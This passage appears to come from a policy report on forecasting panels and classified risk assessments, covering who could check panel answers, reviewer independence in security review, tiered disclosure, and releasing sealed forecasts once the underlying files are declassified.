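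The reports could also provide test questions for Cooke's method. Panel members could forecast how many biology cases a company's next report will contain and learn the answer within months. Such questions would offer a rare way to score members on something close to the attempt rate, although they would partly be predicting how vigilant the company is.

### Who could check the answers

| Design | What the public still couldn't learn | Who could check it |
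|---|---|---|
| Gap between two panels | Which files caused the gap | An auditor who can see both sets of answers |
| Secret report with a public version | The evidence behind the wording, and what the government removed | People cleared to read the full report |
| Official range in a public model | How many plots the range reflects, and how many were hopeless | Anyone for the model, but only cleared people for the range |
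| Weights based on test scores | Whether skill on the test carries over to rare attacks | Anyone, if the test answers are public |

People with clearances can't always check what they are told. The National Academies' committee repeated a DHS statement that appropriate experts vet the department's risk assessments, but added in a footnote that the committee "had no opportunity to validate this claim". The committee also did not judge the quality of the government's risk assessments.

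The reviewers may not be independent either. When the 2008 critique went to DHS for security review, the people who had produced the assessment's technical content read it first, as the department's rules required. DHS sent back a long rebuttal along with its security findings. Those staff were probably best placed to spot a secret, but they also had a reason to dislike the text. An agency could instead give the job to security officers who had not worked on the assessment.

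The pool of reviewers is also small. Of the five people who signed the 2008 summary, two were members of the committee behind the 2024 nuclear report, one was a consultant to it and one reviewed its draft. Bier was also a member of that committee. However able they are, their agreement across the two studies is weaker support than agreement between unconnected reviewers would be.

Participants in the 2026 workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and only people with the right clearance or legal duty see the more sensitive details. Jackson and colleagues note that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive. Workshop participants also wanted a neutral body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation safety, and legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith.

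Outsiders could eventually check some of a panel's work if the agency sealed the panel's answers and released them when the underlying files were declassified. Under the usual ten-year classification term, a forecast made in 2027 would become public in 2037. That would be too late to improve the forecast, but later panels would have their first open record of how much the classified files had helped.
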